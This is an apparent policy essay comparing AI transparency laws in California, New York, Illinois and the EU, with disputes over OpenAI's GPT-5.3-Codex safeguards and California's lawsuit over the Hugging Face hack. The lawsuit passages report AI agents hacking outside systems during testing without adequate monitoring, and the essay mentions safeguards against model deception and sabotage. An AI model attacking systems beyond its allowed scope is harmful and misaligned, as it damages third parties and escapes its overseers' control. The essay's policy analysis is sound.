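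The EU's AI Act requires testing for particular uses, mostly from the company that builds the finished product. For example, a company that uses a general-purpose model in a tool for screening job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk, will have to test the tool against its intended purpose. This division of work seems sensible, though the duties won't apply until late 2027 at the earliest and won't cover most everyday uses.

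| Law | The public | Regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk results | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents | No separate document |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | Capabilities, limits and intended tasks |
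| EU, models with systemic risk | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where necessary | Full framework and model report; serious incidents | As for other general-purpose models |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incidents, within 72 hours | No separate document |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California, plus information from audits | Critical incidents | No separate document |

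The penalties differ even more than the contents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens can't sue over a missing or false report. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

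### New York, Illinois and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amendment then brought it closer to California's law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists items for the transparency report that match California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that a system card can satisfy the reporting requirement. One document can therefore serve both states. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours, and a new state office can write further rules, which could presumably require more detail about testing.

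Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers will have to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls these compliance audits, the first that any US law has required of such companies. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests in its framework, which outsiders now have to take on trust. If the framework didn't include a test of medical summaries, the developer could pass the audit without one.

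California adopted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor.

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws like these. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state laws with a light national framework. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

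The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. An order in June 2026 invited companies to give the government access to models before release, after the White House had considered a stricter approach. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives met President Trump at the end of September and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation.

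### Promises and late reports

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model, covering safety tests and any limitations that affected which uses were appropriate. This promise came closer to connecting tests with uses than SB 53 does, but there was no penalty for breaking it. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, developers including Google and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them.

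Two flagship releases in 2025 fell short of what readers could reasonably expect from these promises. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. People were using both models, and choosing them over rivals, before they could read about the safety tests.

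Both companies have since improved. Google now publishes much more, as its report on Argon shows, and xAI published a card when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. California's law also limits delays by requiring a large developer to publish at least a summary of its risk results by the time it makes a frontier model available to others, though the full details can come later. Calling the model experimental probably wouldn't exempt the developer.

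### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

How well a law can hold companies to their own frameworks depends on how clearly they write them. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with this release. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that risk level, and the group said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

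OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' opinions. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

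The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

The allegation remains unproven, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's defence is still uncomfortable for supporters of the law, because a vague framework protects a company better than a precise one if the company can resolve ambiguities in its own favour on the day it releases a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but a company can argue that it only clarified the wording.

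To learn which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce, a reader has to check two documents. In a post on its plans for SB 53, Anthropic says that it complies through a Frontier Compliance Framework, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, it wouldn't be violating the framework that SB 53 makes binding, but it could still be liable for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

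### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. On that description, Bonta isn't seeking penalties under SB 53 for a missing or inadequate transparency report, though much of the case concerns what OpenAI disclosed.

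Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his claim that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to.

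The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing Bonta's investigation. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

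No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI has published more about the attack than many companies would, including outsiders' findings, so the charge that it lacks transparency isn't obviously fair. But the company chose which incidents to describe and in how much detail. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, he couldn't get a full list of incidents even as the state's chief law enforcement officer.

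### Arguments for and against mandatory reports

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that companies tend to stop publishing voluntary reports when they become inconvenient. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, says a law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition grows. The delayed model cards of 2025 support this argument.

Governments also need the evidence to decide when and how to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies disclose how they manage risks, and officials can use these disclosures to write better rules. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which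 Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill.

The "verify" half is weaker so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much as the paper predicted, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a watchdog group reading public documents. OpenAI had published those documents, so disclosure at least made the challenge possible.

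Under SB 53, every developer covers the same headings, but the law doesn't prescribe the benchmark, the number of attempts or the model version to test, so results can be hard to compare. Two companies can both report a low risk of cyberattacks after running entirely different tests. Requiring the same tests would make comparison easier, but the tests would soon go out of date, and developers might train their models to pass them.

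Cost is a weaker objection for companies that already write 200-page system cards, and cost is one reason for California's $500 million threshold. Conflicting rules could still be expensive. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have avoided duplicated work, but the EU's model report goes mainly to a regulator, so Californians might have received less information.

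Opponents also suspect that large companies use regulation to hold back smaller ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had lobbied against the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That motive wouldn't make a rule bad, but legislators should check whether a new duty reduces risk or mainly adds paperwork that only a large company can afford.

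SB 53 lets developers redact information from their reports to protect their trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This compromise is fair as written, but its value depends on whether officials ask for the full versions, because customers can't tell whether a redaction hides information that would help an attacker or an embarrassing failure rate.

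The last worry is that a legal duty turns reporting into a formality. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its own choice and be honest about it. Lawyers might also advise a company to publish only what the law requires, since specific claims about risk are more likely to turn out false than vague ones. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the danger of making specific claims, but it gives a company no reason to volunteer an unflattering result about tutoring or medical notes that it can legally leave out.
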